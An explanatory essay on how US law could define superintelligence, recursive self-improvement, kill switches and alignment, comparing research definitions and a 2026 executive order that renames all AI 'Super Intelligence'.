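# What superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, kill switch and alignment mean, and why the definitions matter for AI law

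## What a definition does in a law, and why these four terms are hard to define

Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, kill switch and alignment are terms from research on artificial intelligence (AI) that US politicians now use in bills and speeches. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system, and alignment is the degree to which such a system pursues the goals people intend for it. A vague definition of any of these terms does little harm in a research paper, since a puzzled reader can ask the author, but in a statute it can decide whether somebody goes to prison.

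On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a department of AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years. Six days later, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order, told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order does not change what the bill would ban, because the bill has its own definition of artificial superintelligence. Someone who had not read that definition might conclude that the bill would outlaw all AI.

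People who agree that advanced AI needs law still disagree about how the law should treat such terms. Some would prohibit what the term names. Others want a regulator to use measurable proxies for it, and a third group would leave the term out and regulate conduct and harm.

### How a definitions clause works

Many statutes have a section that defines words for the purposes of that statute, and the operative sections then use those words as shorthand. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) distinguishes a rule of scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from a legal definition ("AI means..."). He argues that lawmakers should use a term in a rule of scope only if they can write a good legal definition of it.

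Suppose a statute forbids companies to develop superintelligence, and defines it as an AI that outperforms experts at every cognitive task and can run for months without supervision. The definition determines which companies the law covers and what they must stop doing. A company whose AI doesn't meet both conditions may continue its work. In court, a prosecutor must prove both conditions beyond reasonable doubt, so a defendant needs to defeat only one.

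The federal definition of artificial intelligence, which appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It also describes these systems as perceiving an environment, automatically building a model of it and using that model to formulate options. The definition has no minimum level of intelligence, and an ordinary spam filter that learns from examples seems to meet it. The president's order borrows this definition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so the term "Super Intelligence" in federal correspondence now apparently covers such spam filters too.

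Courts follow a law's explicit definition even when it produces odd results of this kind. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, cites the Supreme Court's rule from *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000) that judges must follow such a definition "even if it varies from that term's ordinary meaning". If Congress defined superintelligence as any program above a certain size, courts would apply the word that way.

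But they would do so only within that statute. Congress had already given AI a different, five-part definition in a defense act for fiscal year 2019. One part covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". Courts generally try to give a word one meaning throughout an act, but Brannon notes that the Supreme Court held in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* that a phrase in the Medicare Act need not mean what it means in the Administrative Procedure Act. Two AI laws could therefore regulate different things under the name "superintelligence".

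A law's title is an even less reliable guide to its meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains that drafters choose short titles for convenience or effect, and that a short title, though part of the law, will seldom settle a dispute about meaning. For example, Congress gave one statute a long name designed to spell PROTECT, which Justice Antonin Scalia shortened to "the Act" when he cited it in 2008.

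### Words that a statute leaves undefined

When Congress doesn't define a word, judges start from its ordinary meaning in everyday speech. Brannon finds that every justice then on the Supreme Court had invoked this rule, though they disagreed about its results. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the majority held that a man who had offered to trade a gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm. Scalia dissented, arguing that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's silver-handled cane in the hall.

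The presumption does not apply to a term of art, which is a word with a specialized meaning in law or another field. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court concluded that "access" has a long-standing technical meaning in computing.

Most words have similar everyday and technical meanings, but the two can differ widely for terms used in AI research. In everyday speech, a superintelligent machine might be any machine much cleverer than a person at something impressive, such as a program that beats every chess grandmaster. Few researchers would call that program superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. In everyday use, a kill switch is a red button that cuts the power, as on a treadmill, and alignment is an adjustment to a car's wheels. If a statute used these words without defining them, each side in a lawsuit would have a respectable argument for the reading that suited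 it.

The meanings of words also change. The Court sometimes applies a word as people understood it when the statute passed, and sometimes finds that the text covers new applications; Brannon gives examples of both. Judges look for evidence of usage in dictionaries and, in some cases, in newspaper databases. A judge who later searches newspapers from late 2026 for "super intelligence" will find the president's sense of the phrase mixed in with the researchers' sense, which gives any legislature a practical reason to write its own definition.

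### Definitions that cover too much or too little

Lawyers have argued since the 1950s about an imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park", which the philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the legal scholar Lon Fuller made famous. If the rule is meant to keep pedestrians safe and the park department defines a vehicle as anything with wheels, the rule bans baby strollers, which endanger nobody. It also bans Fuller's example, a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. But it permits a snowmobile, which runs on a track and skis, and a low-flying drone.

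A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things the law was not meant to cover, as with the stroller, and under-inclusive if it misses things the law was meant to cover, as with the snowmobile. The park's definition has both faults, and narrowing it to fix the first usually worsens the second. For example, a ban on "anything with wheels and an engine" would allow the stroller, but also a cyclist riding downhill at speed.

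The *Reason* opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the same charge of over-inclusion against the Sanders bill, contending that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

Legal writers had discussed these faults piecemeal. Schuett collected the requirements from EU and US law into one list, then tested existing definitions of AI against it.

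| Requirement | What a definition should do | Do definitions of "AI" manage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that the rule aims at | No |
| Precise | Give a clear yes or no in a particular case | No |
| Understandable | Follow natural usage, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Debatable |
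| Practicable | Let people decide with little effort, from information they normally have | Debatable |
| Flexible | Still fit after the technology has changed | Yes |

The ban on over-inclusion comes from proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires. The requirements of precision and understandability come from the European principle of legal certainty and the US constitutional rule against vague laws. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice, so a law that lacks them may work badly but still be valid.

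His examples show how the failures arise. If the law defines AI as a machine able to achieve goals in the world, it covers a game-playing program for no good reason, but might not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence depend on what human intelligence is, which people have long disputed. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a person in conversation cannot tell it from a human, is unworkable in court, because the court would have to run one in every case.

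Schuett calls the verdicts subjective and the list probably incomplete. A more serious objection is that law may not need this much precision. Statutes are full of imprecise words that courts handle well enough, and Brannon notes that legislators often choose general terms on purpose, to cover situations they cannot foresee or to leave the details to an agency. Schuett replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. This reply seems stronger for some laws than for others. Breadth does little harm in the federal definition of AI, which Congress wrote for an act about coordinating research, but it would do a great deal of harm in a law that carried a 20-year sentence.

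He proposes dropping the word and defining whatever causes the risk: a technical approach, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as making decisions without human involvement. These definitions are more precise, but he scores each one alone as still under-inclusive and recommends combining them.

### Some vocabulary of AI

A *model* is a very large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on numbers called *weights*, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, computers run the formula on many examples and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve the output. After training, the weights are saved as a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model, which matters for any law about switching AI off.

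A *system* is the model together with what its provider builds around it, including the chat window, the filters that block certain requests, and the connections to other software. A provider can change the system overnight without changing the model. An *agent* is a system that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. In law, by contrast, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf.

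*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, Senate bill S. 2938 sets the threshold for an "advanced" AI system at more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. The number is precise but rigid, so the bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition by rule, subject to approval by Congress.

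A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". In ordinary use, the class changes with every new release, but a statute that defines it by training compute sets a fixed threshold. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence, but usage varies. Schuett includes systems that exceed human performance, so his term also covers superintelligence.

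### Why these four terms are hard

A park department can check its definition of "vehicle" against actual vehicles, but nobody can do the same for superintelligence, because there may not yet be one to examine. A drafter has to describe it by comparison with people, and then specify which people, at which tasks and by what margin. Schuett doubts that any definition of an AI that exceeds human intelligence in all areas could meet his requirements, mainly because he expects it to be too vague.

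He suggests that lawmakers define the capabilities that might lead there, and defines recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The wording is short and readable, but it does badly on his own list. It covers a chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself, but arguably not the case people worry about most, a model that designs a better successor, because the successor is a different model. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense may not exist yet either, and whether it has begun depends partly on how much human help the definition allows.

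"Kill switch" is hard to define because it could refer to several different mechanisms. Ending one conversation, cutting off one customer and stopping every copy of a model that its developer controls each need a different mechanism, and none of these would stop copies of the weights on computers the developer doesn't control. A law that only required "a kill switch" would let a company choose the cheapest one.

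Alignment is a relation between an AI system and the people whose goals it serves. A system can be aligned with its developer while working against its user, or aligned with a user who means harm to everyone else. The federal definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives" without saying which humans. That omission is harmless in a clause that only distinguishes AI from other software, but a law that required AI to be aligned without saying with whom would leave a judge to decide whose goals count.

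## Superintelligence: the rival technical meanings

Since 1965, researchers who define superintelligence by comparison with people have differed on which people and tasks to use and how much better the machine must be. One definition would cover a machine barely better than the top specialist in each field, while the most demanding would cover only a machine that outperforms a whole research field.

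Definitions of superintelligence differ in four ways. The comparison group can be the median person, the best expert or all of humanity working together. The margin runs from "better" to "far better". Breadth is the share of tasks on which the machine must outperform the comparison group. Some writers also require autonomy (acting without supervision) or power (some control over the world).

### From Good to Bostrom

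Discussions of superintelligence usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good included all intellectual activities because designing machines is one of them, so a machine that met his definition could design better machines than people can.

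No machine could meet this definition if it were read literally. A careful adult already plays perfect tic-tac-toe, so even the best possible machine can only draw. The objection is pedantic when the definition appears in an article about the future of computing, but a defense lawyer could use it in a criminal trial.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The word "practically" leaves room for exceptions. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom argues that they do not qualify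 because they are not intellects and a single brain beats them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Researchers now more often cite the wording of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects rival definitions, quotes the book's description of an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition only tentatively. It replaces "the best human brains" in his earlier definition with "humans", which makes it looser for anyone who hasn't read the earlier one. A strong club player greatly exceeds humans at chess if "humans" means people in general, yet loses to every grandmaster. Bostrom probably still meant the best humans, and researchers usually use "superintelligence"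 in that sense, but a court that had only the 2014 sentence could reasonably read "humans" as people in general.

### Speed, collective and quality forms

The same book describes three possible forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The guide compares the three forms to the ways one baker can be better than another, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

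The speed form shows a gap in the definitions so far, because neither Good nor Bostrom mentions a time limit. Suppose an AI has the skills of an average lawyer but works 1,000 times as fast, so that it does a lawyer's 2,000-hour working year in two hours. It would get an average mark in an exam without a time limit but beat every lawyer in a three-minute exam. Whether it "greatly exceeds" lawyers therefore depends on whether the exam is timed.

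The collective form changes the comparison group. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo that draws on the book, requires the whole system to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. That seems to include today's companies and research institutes, which is a much higher bar than the best individual. But the definition also allows a large number of AIs to be a superintelligence together although none of them is one alone. A developer might run a million copies of a model that is no cleverer than a competent engineer. If a statute required inspectors to test the model, they would test one copy and miss what the copies could do together.

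How much the extra copies add depends on how well the task divides into parts. The reading group's guide gives the example of finding a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Bostrom's definition has no intermediate levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) supplied some. It grades systems separately on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they do that well). The paper's examples date from September 2023, and far stronger systems have appeared since.

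| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
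| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues later renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, reaches Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. It is not an artificial superintelligence, because it does nothing else and the term applies only to a general system at Level 5.

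The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes no difference at the top level, where a system must outperform all humans, including the skilled ones. A system slightly better than the best person at each task would meet Morris and colleagues' definition but not Bostrom's, which requires it to "greatly exceed" human performance.

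"Levels of AGI" is less definite about breadth. The tasks it covers are cognitive, not physical, and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system earns a level by reaching it on "most" tasks. The paper says at one point that passing the majority of a future benchmark is enough for practical purposes. A few lines later it says the required share is expected to be very high, though probably below 100%, and leaves the exact figure open. That is reasonable in a research proposal, but a statute that borrowed the table would have to set the figure.

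Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues classify every system as either "narrow" or "general". Real systems fall in between, so a prohibition that applied only to general systems would invite argument about where the line is.

### The 2025 statement and a higher bar

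In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. An introductory paragraph headed "Context" describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because the definition is outside the call, a law that copied only the call would leave the term undefined.

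"All humans" can mean each person separately, so that the AI need only beat the best person at each task. It can also mean everybody together, so that the AI must beat what humanity could achieve by cooperating. The first reading seems more natural.

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's co-founder and executive director, also used a much looser phrase in the institute's announcement, where he criticized a race toward "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". An AI slightly smarter than an average person could count as "smarter-than-human", and "designed to replace people" describes the developer's purpose, which none of the definitions above mentions.

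Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a much stricter definition, under which a superintelligence performs intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. At minimum, he imagines many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating very well.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also compares the machine with groups. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A system that beat every individual but lost to a large laboratory would therefore be a superintelligence under the 2023 table but not under the 2026 definition. Both papers are from Google DeepMind, and Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both.

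The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because people can do more as their tools improve, which complicates any comparison with them. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human competitors may use AI tools. A statute that did not specify which tools people may use would set a bar that rose every year as AI improved.

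Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They set this "human obsolescence" test aside, partly because it might be an even higher bar.

### The definitions by dial

| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Breadth | Autonomy or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | Far | All intellectual activities | Not required |
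| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much | Practically every field | Not required |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | "Humans" | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest | Not required |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every human | Any | Most cognitive tasks, share unspecified | On a separate scale |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "All humans" | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not required |
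| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts together | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains | Not required |

The last column may surprise readers who associate superintelligence with machines that escape or take over, because a confined system that only answered questions could meet all six definitions. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to an AI that acts as a fully independent agent, because a developer may build a very capable system and choose not to let it act alone. They also rate a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone has released it. Power is also a separate matter, and Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

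Autonomy appears more often in definitions of AGI than in definitions of superintelligence. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy arguably belongs in a legal definition of superintelligence too, because a machine that acts by itself is harder to control than one that only answers questions. But if the definition required autonomy, a company could avoid coverage by having an employee click "approve" before each step.

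### A system that wins 70 tasks out of 100

Suppose testers try a system on 100 kinds of cognitive task. It beats every human on 70 and the median person on 95. On the other five, it does worse than the median person.

This system is not an ultraintelligent machine by Good's definition, because at least one person can match or beat it on 30 of the 100 tasks. Winning on the other 70 also falls short of "practically every field", as Bostrom's 1998 definition requires, and "essentially all cognitive tasks", as the Future of Life Institute's requires. The system is even further from meeting Genewein and colleagues' definition, because it beat only individuals on those 70 tasks.

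Bostrom's 2014 wording gives a less certain result. If "humans" means the best humans, the system does not qualify. If it means ordinary people, 95 tasks out of 100 is arguably "virtually all", and the system qualifies if it outperforms them by a wide margin, which the scores do not show.

Under the DeepMind table, the answer depends on the share of tasks required. The more generous passage in Morris and colleagues requires only a majority, so with 70 the system is a superintelligence. If testers insisted on 90, it would not be. They could not even be sure that it was a Competent AGI, the second level, because that requires performing at least as well as the median *skilled* adult. The median person cannot translate Finnish, so a system can do it better than that person and still be far worse than a translator. The system could reach the Competent level on anywhere from 70 to 95 of the 100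 tasks, depending on how it compares with skilled people on the 25 in the middle.

The figure of 100 also depends on how the testers divide up the work. Suppose mathematics is one of the 70 tasks the system wins. If the testers split it into 201 specialties and the system wins them all, its score rises to 270 out of 300, or 90%, although its abilities have not changed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader objection that a result is only as general as the set of tasks, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. A company would split the subjects its system was good at if it wanted to advertise a superintelligence, and the other subjects if it wanted to avoid a ban.

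The count is also a poor measure of danger. If the five weak tasks include planning over several months, the system may be unable to do much harm by itself. If they are things like judging whether a joke is funny, and the 70 include hacking and persuasion, a regulator might worry a great deal about a system that meets no strict definition of superintelligence.

### How AI companies use the word

Companies that build AI do not have to use a research definition, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic differ over the meaning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He added that ChatGPT was in some big sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and pointed to the hundreds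 of millions of people who rely on it every day. That is a claim about ChatGPT's reach, and wide use does not show that a system is more intelligent than a person.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This makes sense if the limits would cap how far such a system may exceed people. But if they kept AI at or below the level of the best humans, the result would not be a superintelligence under any of the research definitions.

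Meta's executives have used "superintelligence" in two very different ways. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its user well and help with that user's goals. In November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A law that used Zuckerberg's meaning might cover a good phone assistant, while one that used Wang's would cover only machines far beyond Bostrom's minimum.

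Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, used "humanist superintelligence" in 2025 to mean advanced AI that stays in the service of people. "Humanist" and "personal" both describe whom the AI is for, not how capable it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the term "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. This definition requires less breadth than Bostrom's but includes autonomy.

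### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Wang's "1000x" makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. Sceptics doubt that it is a single quantity. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many summarize this pattern in a number called *g*, for general intelligence. A 2016 post on the blog Qualia Computing dismisses *g* as a statistical artifact of culture-bound IQ tests and calls intelligence a "folk concept". It contrasts *g* with Howard Gardner's theory, which has separate musical, spatial, interpersonal and other intelligences. Even IQ scores do not support multiples, because they place a person relative to other people, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

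*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have had a similar argument about machines, largely without consulting the psychologists. The sceptics' case seems stronger for machines, since a program can be the best in the world at Go and unable to do anything else. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not fully general intelligences either, so "human-level" and "general" are different standards.

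One way to supply the missing quantity is to define intelligence as average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, use this definition. The score is the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is how well the system does at the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. No one can calculate the score exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* uses it as theoretical grounding, not as a test. The score also cannot exceed 1, so if humans score more than 0.001, nothing could be a thousand times as intelligent in this sense.

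A simpler reply is that a definition based on tasks does not need a single quantity. Morris and colleagues ask what a system can do, not how it does it, so their definition does not depend on whether its abilities share a common source. If one athlete wins all ten events of a decathlon, we can say who was best without a theory of athleticism or even a points table. This approach works well for a machine that wins at virtually everything, but less well for one that wins 70 tasks and does badly at five. The verdict then depends on how much each task counts, as it would for an athlete who wins seven events and comes last in one.

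The sceptics' point also raises a practical problem that the reply does not solve. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a few tests give a fair idea of how someone will do on the rest. If a machine's abilities are not linked in the same way, testers cannot infer its performance on 100 tasks from its performance on ten, and will have to test all 100.

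## The White House order renaming AI, and what people understand by the words

Every research definition of superintelligence sets a threshold that a machine has to meet. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14434, which the White House published on September 29, 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's term has no such threshold, yet it differs from the researchers' term only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same when spoken.

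### What the order changes

The rule covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of the order's progress, quotes another clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". This probably means that an agency would write "SI" when answering a citizen's letter about AI, not that it could ignore the letter.

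Statutes keep their wording, because a president cannot amend them. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also stay as they are unless someone changes them later, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch to the new term. Trump had already renamed the Department of Defense in much the same way. It has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, but its legal name is unchanged because only Congress can change it.

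The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code calls artificial intelligence. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) and Joe Biden's October 2023 order used the same section to define "artificial intelligence", so all three orders define the same class of technology.

### A bookshop's website as Super Intelligence

That class is very wide. Under the U.S. Code, a system qualifies if it takes in data about its environment, automatically builds a model from the data, and uses the model to formulate "options for information or action" toward an objective people set.

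Suppose a program on a small bookshop's website recommends books by counting which titles sell together. It finds that 60 of the 200 people who bought a certain bread cookbook also bought a guide to sourdough, more than bought any other book, so it shows the guide to the next person who looks at the cookbook. The owner has set the objective of selling more books. The sales records are the program's view of its environment, the table of counts is its model, and the sourdough guide is the option it formulates. The statute sets no minimum complexity for a model, though a lawyer might object that a table of counts is too crude. In a federal report, this program is apparently Super Intelligence, although it can only count sales. A page of staff picks typed in by the owner would not be, because no automated analysis produced it.

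### The reasons for the new name

In a passage of the order quoted by Giella, the White House argues that today's "frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they far exceed what people had in mind when the term "artificial intelligence" was new. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, recounts that the computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in 1955 in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House objects that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump had told the UN General Assembly the week before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

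The complaint about "artificial" has some force, since the word can mean "fake", as in artificial flowers. But reasons that apply to frontier systems don't justify renaming a bookshop's tally. The order also announces "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which implies that SI is a stage beyond AI. Under the order's own definition the two are identical, and programs that meet it have existed for decades.

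Trump has also used the phrase in a way that suits only the strongest systems. On December 4 he said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super", and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark makes sense for a machine that outperforms every human expert, but little sense for everything section 9401(3) covers.

### The definition that was due in November

The borrowed definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law and, where needed, change what existing statutes say about AI. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December, and on December 6 Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning. The draft goes to the president, who can keep it private, so Kratsios may still have met the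 deadline.

He could keep the current broad definition and ask Congress to change only the name. Or he could reserve "Super Intelligence" for the most capable systems, which would fit the order's reasons much better. But agencies would then need another term for spam filters and bookshop tallies, and the order directs them not to use "artificial intelligence".

Even the first option would need careful drafting, because if Congress deleted "artificial intelligence" from section 9401(3), any law that borrowed the term from there would refer to a definition that no longer existed. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorize federal AI research. It also expects the draft to reflect a September speech in which Kratsios argued against new international governance structures.

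Congress may decline to use the new name. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed on X in the first week of December that Congress would not call AI "SI" from 2027, though he cannot bind the other 534 members. He made an exception for frontier language models at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". That exception could lead to the term being used in two senses in Washington. If a committee report followed Lieu's usage, "super intelligence" would mean only the few most capable models there, but all AI in the agency's reply. A statute that covered models near the bar would also be unclear unless it said how far below the bar they could be.

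### Which definition controls

Suppose Congress did pass a law against developing superintelligence, and agencies went on using SI for all AI.

| Where the word appears | What it means there |
|---|---|
| A statute that defines it | What the statute's definition says |
| A statute that does not define it | What a court decides, starting from ordinary or technical usage |
| A federal agency's letter, website or report | All AI, unless the document gives another meaning |
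| A private contract | What the parties agreed, or what a court infers that they meant |

The Sanders bill belongs in the first row, so the order would not affect it. The order would have more influence on a law that left the term undefined. A defendant charged with building a superintelligence would ask the court to use the researchers' meaning, and could cite *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), which called the phrase an existing term of art a week before Trump signed the order. The prosecutor could reply that the government had used the phrase for all AI since September 2026. The defendant would probably win that argument, because the prosecutor's reading would outlaw even spam filters, and Congress would have been much clearer if it had intended that. The court would not have to accept an agency's reading either, since the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must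 decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

If Congress defined Super Intelligence in section 9401, the meaning of "superintelligence" in a criminal ban elsewhere in the code would be harder to settle. The section's definitions apply only "in this chapter", so a broad one would not automatically govern the ban. But a judge interpreting the ban might well consult it, since Congress would have defined a similar-sounding term nowhere else. The ban's drafters could avoid the problem with one sentence stating that the section 9401 definition does not apply.

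### Two vocabularies at once

Most people who encounter the new term will never be in court, so it is more likely to confuse them in guidance and paperwork. For example, the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently announced guidance on corporate compliance. A company that uses software only to sort job applications might conclude from the task force's name that the guidance doesn't apply to it.

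Forms raise a similar difficulty. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Dickey warns that organizations will now have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Suppose a federal questionnaire asks a supplier whether its product contains SI, and the product is a staff-scheduling program that learns from past absences. The supplier's engineers, who know the research term, would answer no, which is wrong because the order's definition covers the program. The agency could prevent the mistake by printing the definition next to the question.

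The same supplier would have to use the old term in California. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" despite "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Wiley adds that federal usage may diverge from international industry standards and companies' own compliance programs, which say AI.

Federal agencies have switched to the new term unevenly. On October 2, the government site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", by Inside the Suits' count. By October 29 the site was called SI.gov and did not use "AI" at all, though one link in the White House's menu still read "AI.Gov". NIST, the federal standards agency, has retitled a web page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative on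 the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names.

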